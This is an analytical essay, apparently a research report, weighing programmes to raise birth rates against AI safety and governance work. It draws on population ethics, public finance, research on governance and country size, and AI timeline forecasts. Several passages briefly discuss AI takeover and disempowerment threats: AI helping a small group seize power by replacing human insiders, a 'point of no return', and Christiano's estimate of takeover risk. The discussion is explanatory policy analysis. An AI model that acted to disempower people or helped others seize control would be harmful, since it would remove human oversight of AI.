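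A v of 5 means that people who are already rich need about 5% more consumption to become 1% better off, so consumption is a slow way to raise wellbeing. A 1% gain in N is still worth the same as a 1% gain in q, not five times as much, because V = p × N × q.

The results depend heavily on v. Setting it at 4.87 everywhere raises population-weighted welfare growth from 5.9% to 10.6% a year, and setting it at 1 lowers it to 4.4%. Across the alternatives that Adhami and colleagues try, population growth's share of welfare growth ranges from about a third to four-fifths. With the original formula, halving the American value of life would imply that in 1960 life was not worth living in 67 of the 101 countries. Adhami and colleagues change the formula so that this can't happen. That is reasonable, since poor people plainly value their lives, but it assumes that life is worth living in every country,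 which a pessimist would dispute. Even the main version has the uncomfortable result that Ethiopia's population growth, though faster than Mexico's, contributed less than a third as much to welfare growth, because the formula values a year of an Ethiopian life at less than one year of Ethiopian consumption.

A newer method makes quality of life look more important. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) infers living standards from changes in the value of a statistical life. It finds that lifetime wellbeing in the United States may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas the usual log formula gives roughly a doubling. The American population grew about two and a half times over the same period, so population growth raised total wellbeing more than quality of life did under the usual formula, but less under the new method. However, if the right interest rate is four percentage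 points higher than the one the paper uses, lifetime wellbeing has fallen by more than half. Estimates this sensitive to the interest rate are too fragile to support a ranking of priorities.

Some of the population growth came from people living longer, which every view counts, rather than from additional lives. In *Supplemental Appendix for Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) recalculate population growth for 24 mostly rich countries with death rates at each age held fixed, in most cases at their 1960 levels. Growth falls from 0.72% to 0.53% a year, so nearly three-quarters of it came from births and migration. In Portugal and Czechia, almost all the growth came from people living longer.

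None of this shows that the total view is correct, as Adhami and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that their method can't show whether fertility is too low. The method treats a 1% chance of never having been born like a 1% shorter life, and anyone with a person-affecting view will reject that step.

### Suffering, human and animal

A world with twice as many people would, other things equal, have twice as many prisoners under torture and twice as many families in war zones. On the total view, the additional happy lives can make up for this suffering. The philosopher Simon Knutsson disagrees, because he thinks it would be immoral to make happy people happier if doing so makes someone else miserable. If he is right, no birth is good in itself, since each carries some chance of a terrible life that other people's happiness can't offset. The value of preventing extinction becomes doubtful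 for the same reason. Taken strictly, the view also implies that an empty world would be better than one with trillions of happy people and a single miserable one, which is about as hard to accept as the Repugnant Conclusion.

Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, raises a related doubt about whether the future will be good at all. Near the end of his life, Parfit leaned towards thinking it would be, writing that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good". Mogensen points out that this falls well short of saying they will. David Benatar goes further and holds that human lives are not worth starting. One reply is that people pay to reduce small risks of death, so they must value being alive. But the friends and projects someone already has can make a life worth continuing even if it was not worth starting. Adhami and colleagues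 concede that the years people pay to keep may be worth more than the average year.

Even if human lives are good, an additional birth could do more harm than good because of the animals raised to feed that person. People killed 65 billion chickens for meat in 2016, nearly nine for every person then alive. If each lived about six weeks, there was roughly one of these chickens alive per person at any time. A human life would then do more harm than good if a year of a chicken's suffering outweighed the good in a year of human life. Most people would say the chicken's suffering matters far less, but if egg-laying hens and farmed fish are also counted, each animal's suffering wouldn't have to be as bad to outweigh the good, and those who give animals substantial weight can't dismiss the possibility.

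One reply is that people also displace wild animals, many of which die young and painfully, so an additional person might reduce animal suffering overall. But the case for births would then depend on what, if anything, insects feel, and we know very little about that. A better reply is that diets can change within the lifetime of a child born today. The objection also applies to AI safety work, since the people it saves eat chickens too. Someone who accepts the objection should probably work on ending factory farming, which is likely to help animals far more per dollar than having fewer humans.

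### Harm to the people who do live

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who greatly admires Geruso and Spears's book, thinks people needn't agree on an ideal population to agree that massive depopulation would be bad. He stresses that depopulation would lower average quality of life as well as the total. If so, it is bad on the average view, and also on person-affecting views, because the people who live through it would be worse off. Chappell also separates the value of a life from any duty to create one. Giving a kidney to a stranger is good but not required, and having a child may be similar.

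His argument depends on evidence that fewer people means worse lives, and Kuruc's best guess is that it doesn't. Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, used simulations and official projections to isolate the effect of low fertility, and found that it is likely to be negative but small, and to arrive only after a long adjustment. Returning to replacement fertility would lower the standard of living for several decades, because children need years of care and schooling before they produce anything. Many of today's adults would therefore live with a lower standard of living and die before it improved.

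Weil studied the United States, which can draw on discoveries made elsewhere, so the harm to a world of a few hundred million people might be much greater. But those people would live centuries from now, and some person-affecting views don't count what happens to them. Depopulation may well be bad on nearly every view, as Chappell claims, but on views that ignore additional lives it looks mildly bad for people alive today, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill or disempower them.

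### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Few people are certain of any of these views. Suppose someone gives probability t to the total view and the rest to a person-affecting view. Let B be the value of a birth programme on the total view, A the value of an AI safety programme on the same view, and A′ its value on the person-affecting view, where births count for nothing in themselves. Births come out ahead only if

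t × B > t × A + (1 − t) × A′

The answer depends on how the two views are put on a common scale. If a life counts equally on both, a long future makes A so much larger than A′ that the total view almost entirely determines the comparison, even for someone who thinks it is probably false. If the views are instead rescaled so that the AI programme matters equally on each, the birth programme comes out ahead only if B is more than 1/t times A. It must then be more than twice as good as the AI programme on the total view if t is 50%, and more than four times as good if t is 25%. Philosophers haven't agreed on which scale to use, but uncertainty about whether additional lives count never strengthens the case for births over AI safety, and on the second scale it weakens that case a lot.

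Giving some weight to Knutsson's view also changes the ranking of different kinds of AI work. If additional lives might be bad on balance, survival might be too, so a programme that only prevents extinction could do either good or harm. Work that makes the future better without making it larger, such as stopping a small group from using AI to seize permanent power, is valuable on every view in the table, though the non-identity problem is its main weak point. A funder who is unsure about population ethics therefore has a reason to prefer governance to work that only increases births or prevents extinction, if anyone can find governance work that succeeds.

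## Whether a larger population governs AI better

Someone who puts AI governance first might still want more births if a larger population would govern AI better. A bigger economy can pay for protection more easily and support more kinds of experts. A younger population spends less on pensions. A large public may also be harder for a small group to dominate. But these advantages are mostly small at population sizes near today's. A funder who wants more people working on AI can also get them far more cheaply by recruiting than by raising birth rates.

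### Spreading a fixed cost

Spears and Geruso imagine a threat, such as an asteroid, that will kill everyone unless somebody pays a large sum to stop it. The sum is the same whether ten billion people are in danger or ten million. If average income is the same in both populations, a 0.1% income tax on the ten billion raises more than a 50% tax on the ten million. At $13,000 per person, roughly today's world average, the two taxes raise $130 billion and $65 billion.

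In general, the tax rate that pays for a fixed cost C is

C ÷ (N × y)

where N is the number of people and y their average income. Halving the population doubles the rate, but that matters only if the rate was high to begin with. Suppose that governing AI well cost $10 billion a year:

| World population | Share of income needed |
|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.008% |
| 5 billion | 0.015% |
| 1 billion | 0.08% |
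| 100 million | 0.8% |
| 10 million | 8% |

A world of one billion people could easily afford the fixed costs of governing AI. The fixed-cost argument is strong for the comparison Spears and Geruso make, between billions of people and tens of millions, but it gives little reason to prefer ten billion people to five billion.

Societies often fail to buy protection they can easily afford, and asteroid detection is another example. In 2005 the US Congress set a goal of finding 90% of nearby asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2020. Open Philanthropy's *Asteroid Detection* cites an estimate that reaching the goal even ten years late would take $50 million a year, when the programme was getting about $20 million. The shortfall was about ten cents a year per American. A world of ten million people could have paid the full $50 million with 0.04% of its income.

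Spears and Geruso suggest that births are also linked to political will. They doubt that a society that won't invest in the people who might live over the next hundred years would invest in people thousands of years away. They call this a "squishy conjecture" and offer no proof. History doesn't clearly support it either, since birth rates were high in the 1950s, when governments were testing nuclear weapons in the open air.

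AI fits the asteroid example only in part. Spears and Geruso restrict the example to external threats and set aside any that become more or less likely when more people are alive. AI is a risk that people create, and a larger economy probably has more companies building it. Some of the cost of safety is fixed, because a method for controlling AI systems is a non-rival idea that costs the same to find however many people use it. Inspecting companies and monitoring systems in use cost more as the economy grows. If the total cost is F + kN, where F is the fixed cost, N is the population and k is the cost each person adds, then the cost per person is F/N + k, and a larger population reduces only F/N.

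### Pensions and care

Low birth rates strain public budgets long before the population becomes small. Spears and Geruso say the difference between Japan's fertility rate of 1.4 and the US rate of 1.7 is massive for welfare systems, though it hardly changes their count of future lives.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85, and fertility has stayed the same long enough for the age structure to settle. If pensions and care for each retired person cost half a worker's wage, the tax that pays for them is half the number of retired people per worker:

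| Long-run fertility rate | Retired people per 100 workers | Under-20s per 100 workers | Tax on wages for pensions and care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.07 (replacement) | 44 | 44 | 22% |
| 1.66 | 56 | 35 | 28% |
| 1.4 | 67 | 29 | 34% |
| 1.0 | 94 | 19 | 47% |

If voters won't accept taxes above 40% of wages, the state has 18% of wages left after pensions and care at replacement fertility, 12% at a rate of 1.66 and 6% at 1.4. At 1.0 it can't cover pensions and care. Having fewer children to educate offsets some of the loss, and later retirement offsets more. If people worked until 70, a population with a fertility rate of 1.66 would have only 38 retired people per 100 workers. But voters resist later retirement too, as the French government found in 2023 when it raised the pension age from 62 to 64.

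Ageing could harm AI governance, most likely because ministers busy fighting over pensions would have little time for AI, and small agencies without broad public support would be cut first. AI governance would still be affordable, since even $10 billion a year is less than 0.01% of the world's income. Chappell (2025), in *Debate*, makes a similar point about climate change, arguing that depopulation would come too late to reduce emissions and might make matters worse because society would be shifting more of its limited resources elsewhere.

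Comparing countries can't show how much ageing harms government. Japan and Germany have capable governments and some of the oldest populations, while many of the youngest countries have weak governments. But people in rich countries live longer and have fewer children, and their officials are better funded, so older countries would tend to have better governments even if ageing did some harm.

### Size and disagreement

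Aristotle thought a populous state could hardly be run by good laws. Economists have a more exact version of his worry. Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, weigh the benefits of large jurisdictions against the cost of governing people who want different things. In a stripped-down version of this trade-off, the cost of government per person is

F/N + hN

where N is the country's population, F is the fixed cost of its public goods and h measures how quickly disagreement grows with size. The cost is lowest when N = √(F/h). If AI made the fixed cost of government four times as large, the best size for a country would double.

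Disagreement can harm a country. *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004) cites several studies in which countries with many ethnic and language groups have worse government and weaker economies. Brookings' *Africa's (Large)4 Problem* attributes poor governance in parts of Africa to a combination of large territory, large population, great diversity and abundant natural resources. One example is Sudan, which had only about 40 million people but was more than a quarter the size of the United States.

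This objection to births is weaker than it looks. In the economists' models, a country becomes more varied when its borders take in more people with different preferences, and a higher birth rate doesn't move borders. If every group in a country grows or shrinks by a fifth, the population changes size but its mix of preferences stays the same, though the mix does change if some groups have many more children than others. Depopulation would therefore lose some of the savings from scale without removing much of the disagreement.

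It also matters whether we mean the population of a country or of the world. Luxembourg had fewer than 500,000 people in 2000 and the highest income per person anywhere. Singapore, with three million, had the fastest growth in income per person between 1960 and 1990. Alesina and colleagues explain this by trade. In their model, a country with a share S of the world's population has access to a market of effective size

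S + (1 − S) × ω

where the whole world counts as 1 and ω measures openness to trade, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If ω is 0, a country with 10% of the world's people has a market ten times as large as a country with 1%. If ω is 0.5, the figures are 0.55 and 0.505, and the advantage falls to 9%.

Knowledge about AI safety should behave similarly. If researchers publish what they find, a regulator in Luxembourg can use work done in California, so the number of people working on the problem worldwide matters more than the number at home. If companies or governments keep the results secret, ω falls and large countries regain their advantage.

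Enforcement depends more on national size. A company that disliked Luxembourg's rules could lose little by leaving that market, but leaving the European Union, with about 450 million people, would be very expensive. Luxembourg gets this leverage from EU membership rather than from population growth. The leverage is also relative. If every country's population fell by a third, each would have about the same bargaining power, and a country that raised its birth rate would gain influence largely by taking it from others. That helps the world only if the country gaining influence regulates AI better than the ones losing it.

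Countries also have to agree with one another. There were 76 independent countries in 1946 and 193 in 2002, so the number of pairs of countries that might have a dispute rose from 2,850 to 18,528. Decolonisation and the collapse of the Soviet Union account for much of the increase, and changing birth rates would do little to reverse it. However, an agreement on AI might need only the few governments whose companies build the most capable systems.

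### Whether numbers stop a few people taking control

The futurist Adam Ford argues that a large, plural public may resist the capture of AI by a small group. A larger population has more newspapers, courts, companies and political movements that a would-be ruler would have to silence or buy. If he is right, a larger population would add lives to the future and also protect its quality.

However, people in larger communities participate less in politics and feel less able to influence anything, other things being equal. This is what one would expect if each person's effort matters less as the community grows. *Population and Politics* (2020), a book about the effects of scale on government, reports this pattern in virtually all the studies it reviews, which cover citizen assemblies, parties and voting, and adds an analysis of turnout.

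*Population and Politics* is more favourable to Ford's argument on institutions. It finds that power is usually less concentrated in larger political units, using measures such as federalism, second chambers of parliament, local control of revenue, and checks and balances. One explanation is that a varied population is hard to govern from a single centre. Another is that people in a large community trust one another less and so want limits on whoever is in charge.

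On this account, a larger population helps by pushing people to build institutions that divide power, but this often fails. China has about 1.4 billion people and one ruling party, while Luxembourg has well under a million people and changes its government at elections. Another ten million citizens wouldn't add much protection in a country that already has independent courts, and wouldn't reliably lead a country without them to create them.

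What protects against a seizure of power may be the number of people whose help it requires. Suppose a plot needs n insiders, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% for 100 insiders. If AI could do the work of all but ten of them, it would fall below 10%. The size of the world's population doesn't appear in the formula. Laws that protect whistleblowers, or that require several independent people to approve dangerous uses of AI, would raise the chance of exposure at any population size. Ford's point is still a reason to value a plural society, but it is a weak reason to pay for more births.

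### What countries' records show

Populous countries are not, on the whole, better governed than others, which suggests that larger populations don't improve government. Of the five most populous countries in 2000 (China, India, the United States, Indonesia and Brazil), Alesina and colleagues count only the United States as rich, and they note that population alone explains little of the differences in growth.

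Janda and Kwak find that, across 212 countries, smallness and wealth together explain between 41% and 67% of the variation in six indicators of how well countries are governed. Wealth may account for most of that, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that having more people is a major advantage.

In *Country Size and Government Effectiveness in Africa*, Amegavi, Langnel and colleagues (2025) study large and small African countries from 1996 to 2019. They estimate the effect of population separately for countries with more and less effective governments, because an average could hide opposite effects. They find that population size matters a good deal, but differently in large and small countries, and they warn against using one strategy for all of them.

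Very small countries also face disadvantages. *Governance and small states*, which covers states of about 1.5 million people or fewer, attributes many of their difficulties to their size. Alesina and colleagues report that government spending takes a larger share of the economy in smaller countries, as expected if public goods have fixed costs. *Government Size and Quality of Governance*, a study of 44 European countries, describes earlier evidence on this relationship as rather mixed.

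None of these studies compares one country at two very different population sizes with everything else the same. Luxembourg and Singapore may be well governed because of their history or location, and people who write about successful small states give less attention to badly governed ones. Still, the well-governed small states show that a few million people are enough to run a capable state in an open world economy. If the world's population fell from ten billion to five billion, many small countries would have a few million people or fewer, but most people would still live in much larger countries.

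### More people or a larger share

The number of people working on AI safety and governance, G, equals the world's population times the share who do this work:

G = N × s

In 2025, about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment, and about 500 on governance, policy and advocacy, according to an estimate based on the staff of more than 100 organisations. Together, they were about 1,100 of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people, or one in 7.5 million.

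The estimate is rough because it leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as university researchers and company staff who do similar work under another name. It may also overcount at broad research institutes, where only some people work on the dangers of advanced AI. But even if the true figure is ten times higher, the share is only one in 750,000.

The world could double G by adding 8.3 billion people (raising N) or by recruiting 1,100 people to the field (raising s). If each recruit costs $300,000 a year, doubling the field through recruitment costs $330 million a year, or 4 cents for each of the 8.3 billion additional people who would otherwise be needed. Over a 75-year life, that is $3 per person. A birth programme would therefore have to produce each additional life for less than $3 to be the cheaper way to double the field, or less than $30 if the field is already ten times larger than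 estimated. No birth policy is likely to come close, though births may still be worth paying for because the lives are good.

Recent growth in the AI safety and governance field has come almost entirely from a rise in the share of people who work in it. A similar estimate for 2022 put the field at about 400 people, so it nearly tripled in three years while the world's population grew by less than 3%. Better counting may explain some of the rise, but nowhere near all of it. The share is also far from any natural limit. Britain alone had about 690,900 full-time jobs in environmental work in 2023, more than 600 times the estimated number of people working on AI safety and governance worldwide.

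Public bodies show how little staffing depends on population. The same 2025 estimate includes these figures for staff working on AI safety, though the bodies' total staff may be larger:

| Public body | Staff on AI safety | Population served | Staff per 10 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 75 | 69 million | 10.9 |
| European AI Office | 50 | 450 million | 1.1 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 10 | 340 million | 0.3 |

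Britain has the smallest population of the three but the most staff. If the United States employed as many staff per resident as Britain does, it would have about 370 instead of 10, with no increase in population.

Another drawback of raising N is that it increases work on AI capabilities along with work on safety. A population that is 1% larger has about 1% more people doing each. If safety depends on whether safety work can keep up with capabilities work, population growth leaves the odds roughly unchanged. Recruiting people into safety work, especially people who would otherwise have built more powerful systems, raises the ratio of safety workers to capabilities workers.

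A larger population would have more of the exceptional people who may be needed to govern AI, but this argument is much weaker for moderate changes in population than for very large ones. Spears and Geruso doubt that a far smaller world would have had enough expertise to develop mRNA vaccines in time for COVID-19, and AI governance also needs specialists in subjects as different as chip manufacturing and liability law. But if ability follows a bell curve, halving the world's population lowers the expected ability of its ablest person by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The loss would be larger if the ablest people are further above everyone else than a bell curve implies. Even then, persuading one outstanding person to move into AI governance would probably help it more than adding millions of people who never work on it.

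The field has plenty of applicants but too few experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers, people who understand both the technology and the policy, and senior managers. Many of the fellowships that train people for technical safety work accept fewer than 3% of those who apply. The shortage of experienced people makes the estimate of $300,000 per recruit too optimistic, because money can't give someone ten years of experience in one year. But a child born today would need even longer than a new recruit to gain that experience.

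### When population would matter again

Population would limit AI governance if it fell so far that there were too few specialists even if a high share of people worked in the field. Suppose governing AI takes 10,000 specialists, about nine times the 2025 estimate, and a society can spare at most one person in 10,000 for the work. That society would need 100 million people. In Spears and Geruso's projection with a fertility rate of 1.66, births fall to ten million a year in 2445, when about 1.2 billion people would still be alive. At the same rate of decline, the population would reach 100 million around 2780.

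*Depopulation and Longtermism* places the danger from disasters somewhat earlier, when only a few hundred million people are left. The projected population falls to 300 million around 2630. If AI still needed human oversight then, a shortage of specialists could become serious, and the fixed costs that are trivial today would start to matter.

Severe ageing could cause trouble much sooner in the few countries that build and regulate the most capable AI. China's fertility rate is already close to 1.0. If it stayed there, the country would approach 94 retired people per 100 workers by around the end of this century, unless people retired later. Such a government might depend on AI to care for the old and to produce the income it taxes, and would then find it hard to restrict the companies that supply the AI. This is probably the best governance argument for caring about birth rates, because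 hiring a few hundred more regulators wouldn't help if the government depended too much on AI to let them restrict it.

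## How births and AI forecasts line up in time

Children take about two decades to grow up, so how much additional births could add to research and governing capacity depends on when very capable AI arrives. Forecasts of its arrival range from next year to the second half of the century. The delay matters little to someone who values additional lives for their own sake, because those lives count from birth.

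### From a law to a working adult

To raise births, a government has to pass and fund a law, and then couples have to respond. They can respond quickly. The economist Sumner notes in *Fertility and the AI event horizon* that births in China rose in 2016 and 2017, just after the one-child policy ended, and then fell steeply. Pregnancy adds nine months, and the child then needs 18 years to reach voting age in most countries, about 22 to start skilled work and perhaps 45 to run a ministry or a large research group. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that the number of children born today determines what society will look like in 30 to 40 years.

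Suppose births rise by 10% worldwide in 2030 and stay 10% higher. If they would otherwise have stayed at the UN's 2026 figure of 132.5 million, about 13 million more children would be born each year. This is a generous assumption. Births have been falling since 2014, according to Spears and Geruso, and no known policy could produce a 10% rise, which would lift the world's fertility rate from about 2.2 to 2.4.

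The first of these children turn 22 in 2052. By the end of 2060, nine annual cohorts have reached that age. They total about 119 million people, roughly 1% of a world population near ten billion. Another 290 million are still under 22, so for decades the policy mostly adds children who need to be raised and taught. The additional adults don't outnumber the additional children until 2074, even without counting the adults' own children.

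### What the AI forecasts predict

The latest expert date comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey from April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If this happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To qualify as AGI, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

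The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 is conditional on agreed AGI arriving this century. They give a 20% chance that it won't, so their overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. That happens around 2057 if the conditional probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) asks users of the forecasting website when a single system will be able to pass several tests. One test is a two-hour conversation with human judges who try to expose the system as a machine, according to a copy of the question on Manifold, a prediction market. In March 2026, the Metaculus forecast was September 2032, according to a page saved by Longterm Wiki. Manifold gives an expected date in 2036. An expected date is an average, so a few very late possibilities can push it well past the median.

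The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects rapid progress. One of its milestones is the automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using for programming. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group's August update made only small changes.

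One of the methods in that update is simple enough to check by hand. Let u be the number of times faster engineers write code with AI than without it. If u − 1 doubles every d months, then

months until automated coder = d × log₂[(u at automated coder − 1) ÷ (u now − 1)]

The AI Futures Project gives Kokotajlo's estimates as a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 2 now and 20 at the milestone. The formula then gives 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in the spring of 2028, counting from August 2026. If the present speed-up is only 1.04, close to the lowest figure Kokotajlo finds plausible, the date moves to the spring of 2030. With a present speed-up of 2, the doubling time would have to be about six years instead of five months to delay the milestone until 2052. Ordinary errors in measuring the trend wouldn't produce such a long delay, so anyone who expects one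 must think the trend will break.

The forecasts became shorter again in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large AI-driven speed-up by November. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI. They wrote the update quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

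| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, as agreed by most of the panel | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | General AI system that passes several tests | September 2032 |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
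| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Brendan Halstead | August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Different definitions explain part of the gap, but most of it must come from disagreement about how fast AI will improve. An AI that replaces programmers may not be able to replace lawyers, and one that beats top experts in a laboratory may not be on sale at an affordable price. However, a single forecaster's dates for different milestones are fairly close together. At the start of 2026, Lifland's median was early 2032 for the automated coder and January 2035 for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything.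 Kokotajlo's two dates were only about a year apart. The April update brought Lifland's later date forward to about mid-2033, about 17 years before the panel's 2050. The panel's conditions about price and availability might explain a few of those years.

The forecasts also rest on different assumptions about policy. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if companies went as fast as technically possible, whereas the expert panel forecasts what will actually happen, including the effects of any laws or wars that slow or stop development.

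Even within the panel, forecasts vary with the question. The experts' answers about AGI imply about a 20% chance of it by 2039, but they gave on average a 35% chance that AI would be at least as important as agriculture by 2040. Apparently many of them think AI could transform society before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

### The chance that the children grow up first

These forecasts give a rough chance that the first additional children reach 22 before each milestone. The calculation is only arithmetic on published figures, and it assumes that the birth policy works in 2030 and, initially, that population size stops mattering once the milestone is reached.

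For the expert panel, multiplying 80% by the conditional 50% gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Spreading the probability evenly between the panel's dates raises this to 43% by the start of 2052. The first additional children therefore have a 57% chance of reaching 22 before AGI. (Strictly, the product of two medians need not be the median expert's own answer, but it should be close enough here.)

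The other forecasts don't extend to 2052, so the table extrapolates them. Halstead's figures imply a 40% chance that the automated coder will not have arrived by January 2030 and a 20% chance that it will not have arrived by January 2035. The table assumes that this probability keeps halving every five years. It extends the Metaculus forecast in the same way, using the upper half of that forecast.

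| Forecast | Milestone not reached by 2042 | By 2052 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, 2026 | 75% | 57% | 47% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 31% | 17% | 11% |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | 18% | 8% | 4% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | 8% | 2% | under 1% |

The timing argument against births is far from decisive on the panel's forecast but nearly decisive on the AI Futures forecasts. However, the 2% is probably too low, because if companies still lack an automated coder in 2035, the most likely reason is that progress has stalled, and a stall could last. Halstead had similar doubts about his model and lowered its 2035 estimate from nearly 90% to 80%. If half of the remaining 20% is the chance that AI stalls for a generation, the chance for 2052 is at least 10%.

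People born under the policy could reach 22 before AGI arrives and still have little influence on it. If AGI arrived in 2056, the policy would have added about 66 million adults, all aged 22 to 26 and mostly in junior jobs. The oldest turn 45 in 2075. Based on the panel's figures, there is a 20% to 40% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then.

However, people may still be able to influence the outcome after a milestone. Zvi distinguishes the date when AI takes over AI research from the "Point of No Return", when human decisions can no longer change what happens. The second date is the one that matters for births. If it comes ten years after AGI, people can still change the outcome in 2052 if AGI arrives after 2042, which has a 75% chance on the panel's forecast. If it comes ten years after an automated coder, the chance on Halstead's forecast is still only 8%. The point of no return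 could also come before AGI, for example if companies gave weaker systems control of something vital. The additional children would then have less time than the table suggests.

The experts behind the panel's 57% also disagree a lot. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel, found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A figure near 57% could therefore combine the forecasts of experts who think the children will probably be in time with those of experts who think they probably won't.

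### How far to trust each kind of forecast

Demographers have the better long-term forecasting record. The UN's 1968 and 1990 projections came within 5% of the total population more than 30 years later, partly because births in any one year are a small part of the total. The UN's forecast of South Korean births in 2023 was 52% too high, but the difference of 120,000 births was about 0.2% of the country's population. If the same error recurred every year for 30 years, it would add up to about 7% of the population.

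The number of 25-year-olds in 2050 is almost known, but births that year are much less certain. Forecasters who disagree with the UN suspect that it reacts slowly. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson that after 60 years of warning about overpopulation, the UN finds it hard to change its message. He is a rival forecaster guessing at the UN's motives, but his guess is consistent with its downward revisions.

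AI forecasts have been much less stable. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, Lifland lists his own and Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI, some of them reconstructed from old remarks:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
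| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland delayed his forecast date by four years between April and November 2025, and a year later he expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. FutureSearch, which tracks individual forecasters, also found that the two men delayed their dates in 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. The Metaculus median, as shown at the time, went from April 2030 in early 2025 to June 2033 that October, then came forward by nine months.

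Such swings matter less for births than they seem to, because every date Lifland has given since January 2024 falls at least 13 years before a child born in 2030 turns 22. His 2021 median of 2060 would have mattered a great deal, because that child would be 30 by then. Over four years he moved his median 25 years earlier, mostly because AI kept improving faster than he had expected. Someone who now relies on the panel's 2050 date should take seriously that the panel may also move its date much earlier.

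AGI forecasts can't be checked yet, but many short-term AI forecasts can, and most of them predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public did worst, AI researchers were also too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July. Todd has some stake in this result because he argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he includes his own misses. He also notes that forecasters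 were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far.

Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert on their panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These problems are some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians haven't formally confirmed the result. If the result holds, it came about a year after a forecast that left a 40% chance of AI not doing this by 2040.

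If all of the panel's AGI dates are ten years too late, the chance that the first additional children reach 22 before AGI falls from 57% to 44%. That weakens the case for births, but 44% is still far above the chance implied by the AI Futures forecasts. The chance would fall to a few per cent only if the panel were also wrong about the 20% probability of no AGI this century.

Some evidence supports the slower forecasts. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task its AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmark would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because, he says, it hasn't published figures of the same quality. The November update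 from Lifland and colleagues depends mainly on METR's estimate for Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. If Anthropic published the same measure of real work as OpenAI, researchers could check whether its acceleration shows up there too.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* may help explain the conflict. Its author finds that AI is strongest on large software jobs whose results are easy to check, the kind of work benchmarks measure best. Even so, the author nearly doubled the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%.

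### If AI slows down

The AI forecasts above could be right about the technology but wrong about the date if companies or governments choose to slow down. In 2026, some heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, wants a slowdown to begin now. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

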